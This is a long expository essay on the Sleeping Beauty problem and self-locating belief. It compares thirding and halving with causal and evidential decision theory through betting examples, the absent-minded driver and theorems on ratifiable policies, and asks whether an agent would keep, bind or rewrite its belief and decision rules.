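# Would an agent keep its rule for self-locating belief and its decision rule if it could rewrite them?

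## Self-locating belief, decision rules and the choice to keep them

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a thought experiment about an agent that cannot tell where in time it is. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening feels the same to her, and she knows the arrangement in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

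*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced the puzzle to philosophers. Robert Stalnaker named it after learning of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and game theorists were already studying similar problems under the heading of imperfect recall. Beauty is unsure about the coin, which is a question about what the world is like, and about the day, which is a question about where she is in it. A self-locating credence is her degree of belief about which instance, place or time is her own. People are rarely in her position, but software can be. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that run as many instances at once without sharing information, and programs that other agents simulate to test them.

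An agent like this needs a rule for its self-locating credence and a rule for choosing actions given that credence. If it could rewrite these rules, it would also have to choose whether to keep them.

### What Beauty should believe

Elga argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. She could be in any of three predicaments: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour one day over the other, so P(T1) = P(T2). The researchers could also toss the coin on Monday night, after the first awakening. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, she would be considering a fair coin not yet tossed, and her credence in heads should be 1/2, which requires P(H1) = P(T1). The three credences are therefore equal, so each is 1/3.

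This answer follows from a general rule called thirding. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, and n(w) the expected number of positions in w at which an agent would have exactly one's present evidence. Thirders set their credence in w in proportion to P(w) × n(w). Heads gets 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2, so the odds of heads to tails are one to two. In cosmology, the same weighting is called the Self-Indication Assumption.

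David Lewis replied that Beauty learns nothing on waking that she did not already expect on Sunday, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the two tails awakenings. He also said that she should update in the ordinary way if someone tells her that it is Monday. This rules out T2, the Tuesday awakening, and leaves her with credences of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in tails before rescaling. Her credence in heads therefore rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed.

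Double halvers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom (2006) defended this position in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* as a hybrid of the other two. His rule is to discard the worlds in which nobody has one's present evidence, keep the prior odds among the rest, and divide the credence in each world among the positions in it. This seems to violate Bayesian updating, because before Beauty learned the day, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday was 2/3. Bostrom replied that Beauty occupies a different position once she knows that it is Monday. The full description therefore has five positions instead of three, and the conditional credence she held while in one position does not determine her credence in another.

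| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halving | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halving | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each rule has awkward consequences, which are easier to see with larger numbers. Suppose that tails brings a million further awakenings after Monday. A thirder then wakes with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads. A follower of Lewis, told that it is Monday, has a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,002 in heads. Bostrom raised both objections. He illustrated the one against thirding with a philosopher who hears of two equally well-supported physical theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher announces, without any experiment, that the more populous theory is about a trillion times as likely. Bostrom argued that a thirder must draw the same conclusion when the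 extra observers share the thirder's own evidence.

He described a bet as an objection to Lewis. Beauty, who knows that it is Monday, wins $1,000 if ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and goes through a million more days, forgetting each one. By Lewis's rule her credence in ten heads is about 99.8%, so the bet appears to be worth $798 to her. At the ordinary odds of 1 in 1,024, she loses about $99,900 on average.

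Double halving has trouble with irrelevant detail. Suppose the researchers toss a separate fair coin for each awakening to decide whether to paint the room red or blue. The probability that the room is red on at least one awakening is 1/2 if the main coin landed heads and 3/4 if it landed tails, so a double halver who sees red lowers her credence in heads to 2/5. She would do the same if she saw blue, and she knows this before she opens her eyes.

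In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) uses principles that Lewis's followers accept to argue that a Beauty who has been dreaming must lower her credence in heads when the researchers wake her. Ackermans also responds to Wolfgang Schwarz's 2025 defence of Lewis's view.

### What Beauty should do

Beauty's credence in heads does not by itself determine whether she should take a bet. Suppose her credence is 1/2, and at every awakening the researchers offer her the same bet, which wins her $12 if the coin landed heads and loses her $10 if it landed tails. The two leading decision theories disagree about whether she should treat her choice on Monday as evidence about her choice on Tuesday.

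Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Accepting the bet on one day does not cause Beauty to accept it on the other. She considers a $12 gain and a $10 loss equally likely, which gives an average gain of $1, so she accepts.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, given that it performs that act. Beauty has the same evidence and reasons the same way at both awakenings, so if she accepts the bet now, she can expect to accept it at the other awakening too. Tails would then cost her $20, and her average result would be a loss of $4, so she refuses.

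On Sunday she would have agreed with the refusal, since accepting every time loses $4 on average. But CDT need not be the source of the error in the causal calculation. If Beauty keeps CDT and changes her credence in heads to 1/3, the bet is worth $4.00 minus $6.67, and she refuses. The two rules therefore have to be judged together. Several theorems give precise conditions under which every policy that is best in advance is also acceptable at each decision, both for CDT with thirding and for EDT with double halving.

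The same disagreement arises when an agent faces a copy of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers two identical deterministic agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, a CDT agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. An EDT agent takes its own act as conclusive evidence of the copy's act, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

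### Before the problem and inside it

A policy gives an act, or a lottery over acts, for each state of evidence the agent might have. Tewolde and colleagues define the ex ante optimal policy as the one with the highest expected payoff before the problem begins. A lone agent may need a lottery if it has imperfect recall, but never if its memory is perfect. For example, a recommendation program running on thousands of phones that are out of contact may need a lottery if its designers want it to try different things on different phones. The best policy can also be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

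Inside the problem, the agent has only its present evidence, its self-locating credence and one act to choose. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it by a single act. With CDT and thirding, Beauty checks this by imagining that she changes her act at this awakening only and follows the policy at all the others, including those that feel the same. With EDT and double halving, she imagines changing her act at every awakening with the same evidence and following the policy at the rest.

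An agent with imperfect recall may not want to carry out the plan that was best at the outset, even though its preferences over outcomes have not changed. Battigalli (1997) attributes this point to Piccione and Rubinstein. This form of dynamic inconsistency differs from the more familiar kind, in which a person's tastes change over time.

Under CDT, the agent's preference also depends on how early it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000. Once the boxes are in place, a CDT agent takes both, since its act cannot change their contents. Earlier, the same agent may prefer to commit to taking only the opaque box, because the commitment could cause a favourable prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise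 the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment made after birth could have this effect, so CDT favours taking both boxes at every later time. They judge policies by an evidential standard of what is best in advance, which favours taking only the opaque box.

An updateless agent always acts on the policy that is best by a fixed earlier prior, whatever it has learned since. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and asks an agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they pay the agent $10,000, provided the agent is disposed to pay the $100 on tails. Before the toss, that disposition has an expected value of $4,950. Once the coin lands tails, an agent that updates on the result has nothing to gain by paying and keeps its money, but an updateless agent still pays. Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *In defense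 of anthropically updating EDT* points out that, as a result, an agent's rule for self-locating belief makes no difference to its acts if it follows an updateless form of EDT.

### Keep, bind or replace

An agent that foresees a conflict between its plan and its later choices can keep its belief and decision rules and accept the results. It can instead bind itself to a future act or policy, so that its later self cannot choose otherwise. Or it can replace both rules with another, such as an updateless rule.

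An agent that binds itself settles a decision in advance, so that its later self doesn't make it. The term "binding" comes from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Wolfgang Schwarz explains it with Newcomb's problem, where a person who binds herself to take one box makes her future self carry out the plan without deliberating. Schwarz also describes how binding could lead an agent to replace its decision theory. The agent might first bind itself to act, in every problem, as agents who do well in that problem act. It might then stop doing so blindly and choose each act because successful agents are disposed to perform it, which would give it a new decision theory. Schwarz lists several proposals of this kind, including functional decision theory and Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory.

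DiGiovanni argues that an agent can bind itself to one policy and still keep its rule for self-locating belief and its decision rule for everything else. One objection is that an agent that commits itself to ignore its later credences may not really hold them. DiGiovanni replies that a decision rule ranks the available acts, and binding makes some acts unavailable. The agent still forms credences by its old rule, and it still acts on them in any decision where it hasn't already bound itself.

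A rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it, offered a free choice of successor rules, sees no gain in replacing it. A stable rule may therefore tie with a rival. "Self-recommending" is an older term for a closely related property, which Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham have discussed. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits choosing itself when used to choose a decision theory. Pettigrew shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test and counts this against them.

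Whether an agent would keep its rules can depend on when it gets the chance to rewrite them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, Soares and Fallenstein note that, by CDT, someone who edits one agent's code after the copying should make that agent defect, because the edit affects only one of the two players. A programmer who writes the code before the copying determines both moves and does better with an agent that cooperates.

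### Permitting, selecting and keeping

People easily confuse three questions about a pair of rules. The first is whether the pair permits the best policy, so that the agent can follow it without wanting to depart. The second is whether the pair selects that policy by ruling out the worse ones. The third is whether the agent would keep the pair, judging by its own standards. A small example shows how these questions differ.

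Suppose there is no coin. The researchers wake Beauty on both days, again with no memory carried over, and each time she presses a green or a grey button. Green on both days pays $10 in total, grey on both days pays $6, and one of each pays nothing. If a CDT Beauty expects to press green on the other day, she has no reason to press grey now, so CDT with thirding permits the best policy. But if she expects to press grey on the other day and presses green now, she would get nothing instead of $6. Always pressing grey is therefore ratifiable too, and CDT with thirding does not select the better policy.

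An EDT Beauty does better here because she takes pressing green now as evidence that she presses green on the other day. Her advantage disappears if Monday's room is always red and Tuesday's always blue. Her evidence then differs between the days, and under the definition Tewolde and colleagues use, changing her choice in the red room does not change her policy for the blue room. Always pressing grey therefore becomes ratifiable for her too. Cooper and colleagues accordingly call the best policy "compatible with" CDT and thirding, and allow that several policies may meet the same test.

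Whether Beauty would keep her pair of rules depends on the policy she expects it to lead to. On Sunday, a CDT Beauty who expects to press green has nothing to gain from a change. One who expects to press grey would pay up to $4 to bind herself to green, although her pair permits green in both cases. An agent can have reason to drop a pair that selects the best policy in every other problem it faces if someone offers a million dollars to anyone who uses a different rule. Philosophers disagree about whether such an incentive shows any fault in the rule. An agent can also keep a pair that forbids the best policy. The copied CDT agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if its programmer had made both copies cooperate, but because it can rewrite only its own code, it sees no gain in becoming a cooperator.

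## Why causal decision theory fits thirding and evidential decision theory fits halving

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, the researchers offer her a ticket at price x. The ticket pays 1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. She knows about the offers in advance and cares only about her total winnings.

On Sunday she can work out the right price without any self-locating credence. If she buys every time, heads costs her x, because she wakes once and holds a worthless ticket. Tails gives her two tickets, with a profit of 1 − x on each. Her average profit is ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), which equals 1 − 3x/2. She therefore profits on average from buying at any price below 2/3.

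### Four prices for one ticket

When a thirder who follows CDT wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3. She counts only the ticket in front of her, so she will pay up to 2/3 for it.

A double halver who follows EDT will also pay up to 2/3, for a different reason. Her credence in tails is only 1/2, but she expects to make the same choice at every awakening. If she buys, she expects to lose x on heads or gain 2(1 − x) on tails, with equal credence in each, as in the Sunday calculation.

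The other two combinations give the wrong maximum price, one too high and the other too low. A thirder who follows EDT gives credence 2/3 to tails and also expects to buy two tickets if the coin lands tails. She values buying at 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x), or 4/3 − 5x/3, so she pays up to 4/5. A double halver who follows CDT gives credence 1/2 to tails and counts only one ticket, so she pays up to 1/2.

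| Combination | Credence in tails | Tickets counted on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's plan | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| EDT with double halving | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| EDT with thirding | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |
| CDT with double halving | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent wakes a second time, and her calculation should count that awakening once. The CDT thirder counts it by raising her credence in tails, and the EDT halver counts it by doubling the stakes. The EDT thirder does both, which counts it twice, so at a price of 0.75 she buys and loses an average of 0.125 per experiment. The CDT halver does neither, so at a price of 0.60 she turns down tickets that would have earned her an average of 0.10 per experiment.

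The gap widens with more awakenings. If tails brings n awakenings, the break-even price on Sunday is n/(n + 1), and both matched pairs give that price. The EDT thirder pays up to n²/(n² + 1), while the CDT halver still pays only up to 1/2. With ten awakenings, these three prices are about 0.91, 0.99 and 0.50.

EDT fits double halving but not Lewis's version of halving. Suppose the researchers sell only one ticket, on Monday, after telling Beauty what day it is. Its break-even price in advance is 1/2. Once told that it is Monday, thirders and double halvers both have a credence of 1/2 in tails. Beauty has this evidence at only one awakening, so CDT and EDT agree. A follower of Lewis has a credence of 1/3 in tails, so she would refuse the ticket at 0.40 under either decision theory.

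### Bets in general

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proves that this agreement holds for every bet of the same kind. Let P(w) be the agent's credence in a world w, leaving aside where in w she is. As in the rule for thirding, n(w) is the number of positions she might occupy in w. Let X(w) be what she gains in w each time she accepts the bet. She expects in advance to profit from accepting at every position when the sum of P(w) × n(w) × X(w) over all worlds is positive.

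A CDT agent who uses thirding has a credence in w of P(w) × n(w), divided by a constant that makes her credences add up to 1. She multiplies this by X(w), the gain from accepting once, and sums the products over w. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the sum, so she accepts exactly the profitable bets. An EDT agent who uses double halving has a credence in w of P(w), and her gain from accepting is n(w) × X(w) because she expects to accept at all n(w) positions. Her products are the same apart from the constant. Briggs calls these betting odds "thirder odds", although a halver who follows EDT uses them too.

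The proof requires that the agent is certain she bets the same way at all positions she cannot tell apart within a world. It also requires that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin and brings her nothing except the stated payoff. Briggs uses the result to show that neither matched pair is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Briggs also gives an argument that doesn't involve betting. The Brier score measures a credence's inaccuracy as its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If Beauty's credence in heads is h, she scores (1 − h)² at a heads awakening and h² at each tails awakening. Her expected total score is ½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. If she first averages the scores within each world, the second term becomes ½h² and the expected score is lowest at h = 1/2.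 Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should minimise the total and evidential decision theorists the average. On this view, one has to settle which decision theory is right before settling what Beauty should believe.

### Additive games

A bet gives Beauty two options, to accept or refuse. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves a result for CDT that allows any number of options and any pattern of evidence across awakenings. The result covers what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what evidence she has when she does. The amount each act adds to her total payoff also doesn't depend on what she does at other awakenings.

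In an additive game, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest expected total. Because the payoffs add, one can consider each state of evidence separately. Each awakening contributes to the expected total the probability of the coin result that produces it times the payoff from her act there. Her credence in each awakening with her present evidence is proportional to that probability, so the act that looks best to her when she wakes is the one that adds most to the total. Apart from ties, CDT with thirding therefore recommends only the best policy in these games.

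Conitzer shows that a halver who follows CDT can fail even in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty set-up. Suppose the left button pays 3 at a heads awakening, the right button pays 2 at each tails awakening, and neither pays otherwise. The halver values left at 3/2 and right at 1, so she presses left. But always pressing right averages 2 per experiment, more than the 3/2 from always pressing left.

A small change to the payoffs makes the EDT thirder press the worse button, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out to Conitzer. If left pays 5 on heads, always pressing left is the better policy, with an average payoff of 5/2. But the EDT thirder values left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so she presses right.

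Conitzer does not think this settles what Beauty should believe. A halver who follows CDT can reply that once she is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, and that Sunday's average no longer matters to her. For a thirder, the two aims coincide in additive games, which Conitzer considers a merit of thirding but not a decisive one.

### The absent-minded driver

Many problems are not additive, because an act at one point changes what happens at another. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) gives the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot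 remember whether he has already passed the other.

He cannot plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The policy's expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

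Suppose he has adopted this policy and finds himself at an intersection. He expects to reach the first intersection on every trip and the second on 2/3 of them, so as a thirder he has a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first. If he follows CDT, he considers changing his act here while keeping p = 2/3 at any other intersection.

Exiting now gives him 0 if he is at the first intersection and 4 if he is at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first, he has a 1/3 chance of exiting at the second and a 2/3 chance of passing it, for an expected payoff of 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The expected value of continuing is therefore also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the lottery, and the policy is ratifiable.

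Under other policies one act looks better than the other, and the difference always points towards the optimum.

| Chance of continuing | Credence in first intersection | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Slope of 4p − 3p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The bottom row shows the original puzzle. A driver who is not allowed to randomise plans to continue, arrives at an intersection, and calculates that exiting is worth twice as much as continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox because he already knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

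The figure of 1.6 is higher than the policy's value of 4/3 because the two are averaged differently, not because the driver has found a way to gain anything. The policy's value is an average over trips. At the intersection, the driver's credences weight each trip by the number of intersections he reaches on it, so a trip that ends at the first exit, which yields nothing, gets less weight than one that reaches both intersections.

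The result of the check depends on thirding. A double halver divides his credence in each route equally among the intersections on it, so under the same policy his credence in being at the first intersection is 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. Under CDT he would then value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would want to depart from the best policy.

The check also assumes that the driver's other act stays fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as treating the choice at the other visit as if a "twin-self" made it. They found the assumption intuitively appealing but not always valid. A driver who could reset his whole policy at the intersection would reach a different answer.

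### The general theorem for CDT and thirding

In each row of the table, the slope equals the value of continuing minus the value of exiting, multiplied by the expected number of intersections visited. At p = 1/2, for example, the difference is 2/3 and the expected number of visits is 3/2, so the slope is 1.

A similar relation holds in any problem where the agent may have the same evidence several times. Let V be the value of a policy before the problem begins. For a state of evidence I, let F(I) be the expected number of times that the agent has this evidence under the policy. Let C(a, I) be the value that a thirder who follows CDT gives to act a on having that evidence, assuming that the policy governs every other choice. Then the rate at which V changes as the probability of a at I increases is

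F(I) × C(a, I).

Tewolde and colleagues prove this as a lemma. They credit this way of describing the policies a CDT thirder can accept to Piccione and Rubinstein and to 2022 work by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

The proof begins with the agent shifting a small probability ε from act b to act a whenever it has evidence I. The shift applies at every position with that evidence, since the agent can't tell them apart. It changes the agent's act at exactly one of those positions with probability proportional to ε, and at two in the same run with probability proportional to ε², which is negligible for small enough ε.

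To first order, the change in V is therefore a sum over single departures. Each position contributes ε, times the probability of reaching it, times the difference in value between taking a and taking b there while following the policy everywhere else. A thirder's credence in each position is the probability of reaching it divided by F(I), so the sum is ε × F(I) × [C(a, I) − C(b, I)]. A CDT agent compares acts by imagining a single departure, and thirding weights the possible positions of that departure in proportion to the probability of reaching them, as the derivative does.

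Any change of policy is a combination of such shifts. As the agent moves from its present policy towards another, the initial rate of change in V is a sum over states of evidence I. Each term is F(I) times the amount by which a CDT thirder prefers the other policy's lottery at I. If the agent sees no gain in departing from its policy at any evidence it might have, every term is zero or negative. If it sees a gain somewhere, a small shift at that evidence alone raises V. A policy is therefore compatible with CDT and thirding if and only if V has no positive directional derivative towards any other policy.

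No step from an ex ante optimal policy improves V, so every such policy passes. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this half of the theorem in 1997. The converse fails because a policy at a local peak or a flat point also passes. The policy of always pressing grey passed this way in the two-button example.

Tewolde and colleagues state the full equivalence in terms of optimisation, where the policies that pass are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the problem of maximising V. A programmer can therefore look for a compatible policy with standard gradient methods, repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in whichever direction raises V, without calculating any self-locating credence.

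### The counterpart for EDT and double halving

Under EDT, the agent imagines changing its act at every position where it has its present evidence, so large changes count as well as small ones. A policy is compatible with EDT and double halving if and only if the agent could not raise V by changing only its lottery over acts at any one state of evidence it might reach.

The proof for EDT is shorter than the one for CDT. A double halver rules out the courses of events in which evidence I never occurs, and divides the prior probability of each of the others by P(I), the probability that I occurs at least once. The agent's choice at I cannot affect P(I), because whether the agent has this evidence a first time depends only on what happened earlier. Nor does the choice affect the ruled-out courses of events, so V equals a constant plus P(I) times the EDT value of the lottery. The same lottery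 therefore maximises both V and the EDT value.

How the halver divides its credence among positions within one course of events does not affect this. If the same evidence occurs three times, each position gets a third of the credence, but all three lead to the same total payoff, so that payoff is still weighted by the full credence.

For the driver, P(I) is 1, since he is certain to reach an intersection. His EDT value for continuing with probability q is 4q − 3q², so he picks q = 2/3. He values this at 4/3, whereas the CDT thirder's figure was 1.6. He has to compare lotteries as well as plain acts. If he compared only plain acts, a driver whose policy is always to continue would keep it, because its payoff is 1 and the payoff of always exiting is 0. He would miss the 4/3 he could get by continuing with probability 2/3. A CDT agent doesn't need to compare lotteries, because for a single departure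 a lottery is never better than the best act in it.

The EDT test is stricter. Tewolde and colleagues show that any policy compatible with EDT and double halving is also compatible with CDT and thirding, but the reverse does not always hold. They also show that the two tests coincide when the agent never has the same evidence twice in one course of events. In that case, the two credence rules agree, and changing the action at every position with the same evidence changes it at only one position in any course of events.

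Unlike the CDT theorem, the EDT theorem has a weak point. It assumes that an act is evidence only about what the agent does when it has exactly the same evidence. Conitzer gives an example with a three-sided coin that lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a red room if the coin lands heads, once in a blue room if it lands tails, and once in each room if it lands on its edge. At every awakening, the left button pays 3 if the coin landed heads or tails, and the right button pays 2 if it landed on its edge. Always pressing left pays 2 on average, and always pressing right pays 4/3.

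In the red room, a double halver has a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in edge. The two rooms are symmetrical, so she may well treat her choice in one as evidence of her choice in the other. Pressing left is then worth 3/2 to her and pressing right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, so she presses right and gets the worse result. A thirder with EDT has the same credences and makes the same mistake. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a related case in which both kinds of EDT agent accept a sure loss. A CDT thirder counts only the button in front of her, values right at 1, and correctly presses left.

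Beauty's mistake is to use the colour of the room to rule out tails while treating her choice as if it covered both rooms. If she ignored the colour when forming her credences, she would give each result 1/3, and EDT would lead her to press left. An EDT agent can avoid the problem this way if it can tell which of its other decisions are bound to match its present one.

### Programs without memory

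The driver passes at most two intersections, but a program may receive the same input any number of times. Both theorems extend to memoryless environments, in which the agent chooses each act from its current observation alone. At each step, the environment's state produces an observation, and the agent's act then determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. Several states may produce the same observation, and the agent may return to one state repeatedly, but the expected number of steps must be finite.

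For CDT, the proof is almost unchanged. The expected number of visits to a state replaces the probability of reaching a position, and a thirder's credence in each state is proportional to that number. If the policy gives positive probability to an act that a CDT thirder would calculate to be worse than another, shifting a little probability to the better act raises the value of the whole run. Every policy that is best in advance therefore passes the test, however many times the loop repeats. The EDT argument also carries over, because the agent's response to an observation cannot affect whether it ever receives that observation. The argument still has the same weakness when choices match across different observations.

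### What the theorems assume

Cooper and colleagues say that in the setting of these results, all dependence runs through exact copies. The derivative calculation assumes that when the agent becomes slightly more likely to take an act, the chance of that act rises by the same amount at every position with the same evidence. A sibling who only tends to reason similarly may respond by more or less, and then the expected number of positions no longer gives the right weights.

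The instances must also share one payoff. An EDT halver who cared only about the ticket in her hand would not double the stakes on tails, so she would pay 1/2 for it instead of 2/3.

The agent must be able to randomise independently each time it chooses. Suppose that the driver's only random device is a coin that he tosses in the bar, and that he does the same thing at both intersections depending on how it landed. He can never get home, so his best policy is always to continue, with a value of 1. But when he reached an intersection, as a thirder with CDT he would value exiting at 2, so the best policy available to him fails the test. Cooper and colleagues find that the independence assumption is also needed in their more general setting.

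In Conitzer's game *Three Awakenings*, Beauty wakes three times, whatever happens, and presses left or right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses right once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. Conitzer assumes she is certain that she makes the same choice at both of the other awakenings. If she presses left at both, pressing right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If she presses right at both, pressing right now raises it from nothing to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses right every time and gets $100, although always pressing left would have paid $200. Her credences cannot be at fault, because there is no coin and the three days are alike.

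If she can randomise independently, the best policy is to press right with probability about 0.15, which pays about $221 on average. At that probability the two buttons are equally good by her CDT calculation, as the theorem requires. Always pressing right also passes the test, so she could still end up with $100.

The same holds for the Waking Game, which James Shaw used in 2013 to argue against thirding. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails. On heads, left pays $400 and right pays $200. On tails, she gets $100 for always pressing left and $200 for always pressing right. If she presses left on some days and right on others, she gets $200 if she pressed left on Monday and $100 if she pressed right. Shaw rules out randomising. A CDT thirder who expects to press the same button on all the other days then presses right and gets $200, although always pressing left averages $250.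 If Beauty can randomise independently each day, the best policy is to press left about 91% of the time. It averages about $252, and a CDT thirder can follow it without wanting to depart from it.

Conitzer uses a variant of *Three Awakenings* to warn against judging credences by the money they earn. The coin now lands heads 99% of the time, and on heads the game is the same as before. On tails, each press of the left button pays $100 and the right button pays nothing. If Beauty has the correct credence of 99% in heads and cannot randomise, she always presses right and averages $99. If she wrongly has a credence of 1% in heads, she always presses left and averages $201.

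## Choosing before the experiment: keep the pair, bind a policy or rewrite

On Sunday there is only one Beauty, and she knows what day it is, so thirding and double halving give her the same credences. CDT and EDT also agree about what she should do then, provided nothing in the problem already depends on how she is disposed to choose. Whichever pair of rules she has, she can judge a proposed change by the average payoff she expects from the experiment. Offers made after she wakes are harder to judge, because by then she may already have acted.

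### What each option is worth

Suppose Beauty can, on Sunday, keep her pair of rules, bind herself to a policy, or rewrite herself as an updateless agent. Let V(π) be the value of policy π as judged on Sunday, and let V* be the highest value of any policy.

If she keeps her pair, she gets V(k), where k is the policy she will in fact follow. The pair may permit better policies than k, but she gets their value only if she follows them. If she binds herself to an ex ante optimal policy, she gets V* minus the loss from binding. If she rewrites herself, she gets V* minus the loss from rewriting, as long as her successor finds an optimal policy. A binding covers one problem she has foreseen, whereas a rewrite changes how she chooses in every later problem, so the loss from rewriting includes anything she loses in those problems.

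The agent does best to keep the pair when the shortfall, V* − V(k), is no greater than the smaller of the penalties for binding a policy and rewriting the pair. If neither change carries a penalty, she sees no gain in either change exactly when k is optimal. So, for this choice, a pair is reflectively stable exactly when it will select an ex ante optimal policy.

Matched pairs meet this condition in many problems. CDT with thirding meets it in Conitzer's additive games, where the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. A CDT thirder also has nothing to gain in the absent-minded driver problem, because the driver's value, 4p − 3p², has a single peak at p = 2/3 and no other policy is ratifiable for him. EDT with double halving meets the condition whenever the agent has only one state of evidence, because every policy it can then accept is ex ante optimal, as Tewolde and colleagues observe.

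An agent doesn't need to bind itself merely because its credences will change. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) shows why. A passenger rides along the driver's highway in a car he does not control, which leaves at each exit with probability 1/2. At the start and on reaching each exit, he is offered a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, his credence that it will is 1/4, so a ticket loses him $5 on average. On reaching an exit, his credence is 2/3 that it is the first and 1/3 that it is the second, so his credence that the car will pass both is 1/3. A ticket is now worth $3.33 more than it costs.

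He would refuse the ticket at the start and buy it at the first intersection, although he knew all along that he would get there. But he has no reason to stop himself from buying, because buying at every intersection gains him $5 on average. He loses $30 with probability 1/2, loses $60 with probability 1/4, and gains $140 with probability 1/4. So at the start he prefers the plan of refusing there and buying later. His pair also selects this plan, since buying at one intersection is better whatever he does at the other.

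### Two awakenings and two buttons

In the case of the green and grey buttons, CDT with thirding permits the best policy without selecting it. A version with smaller payoffs makes it easy to work out every ratifiable policy and the price of a change. Beauty wakes twice, cannot tell the awakenings apart, and presses A or B each time. She gets 2 in total if she presses A both times, 1 if she presses B both times, and nothing if she presses one of each.

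Suppose she presses A with probability p at each awakening. The value of this policy is

V(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1.

Once awake, a CDT Beauty treats her other choice as fixed. Let p be the probability that she presses A at the other awakening. Pressing A is worth 2p, because it pays 2 if she also presses A there, and pressing B is worth 1 − p. She prefers A if p is above 1/3, prefers B if p is below 1/3, and has no preference at 1/3. She therefore has three ratifiable policies: always press A, always press B, or press A with probability 1/3.

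| Policy she expects to follow | Value of A now | Value of B now | Value on Sunday | Most she would pay to bind herself to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lottery in the middle row is the worst policy. By the derivative theorem, a CDT thirder is indifferent between the two acts wherever the slope of V is zero, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The driver's lottery was at a maximum, while this one is at the lowest value of V.

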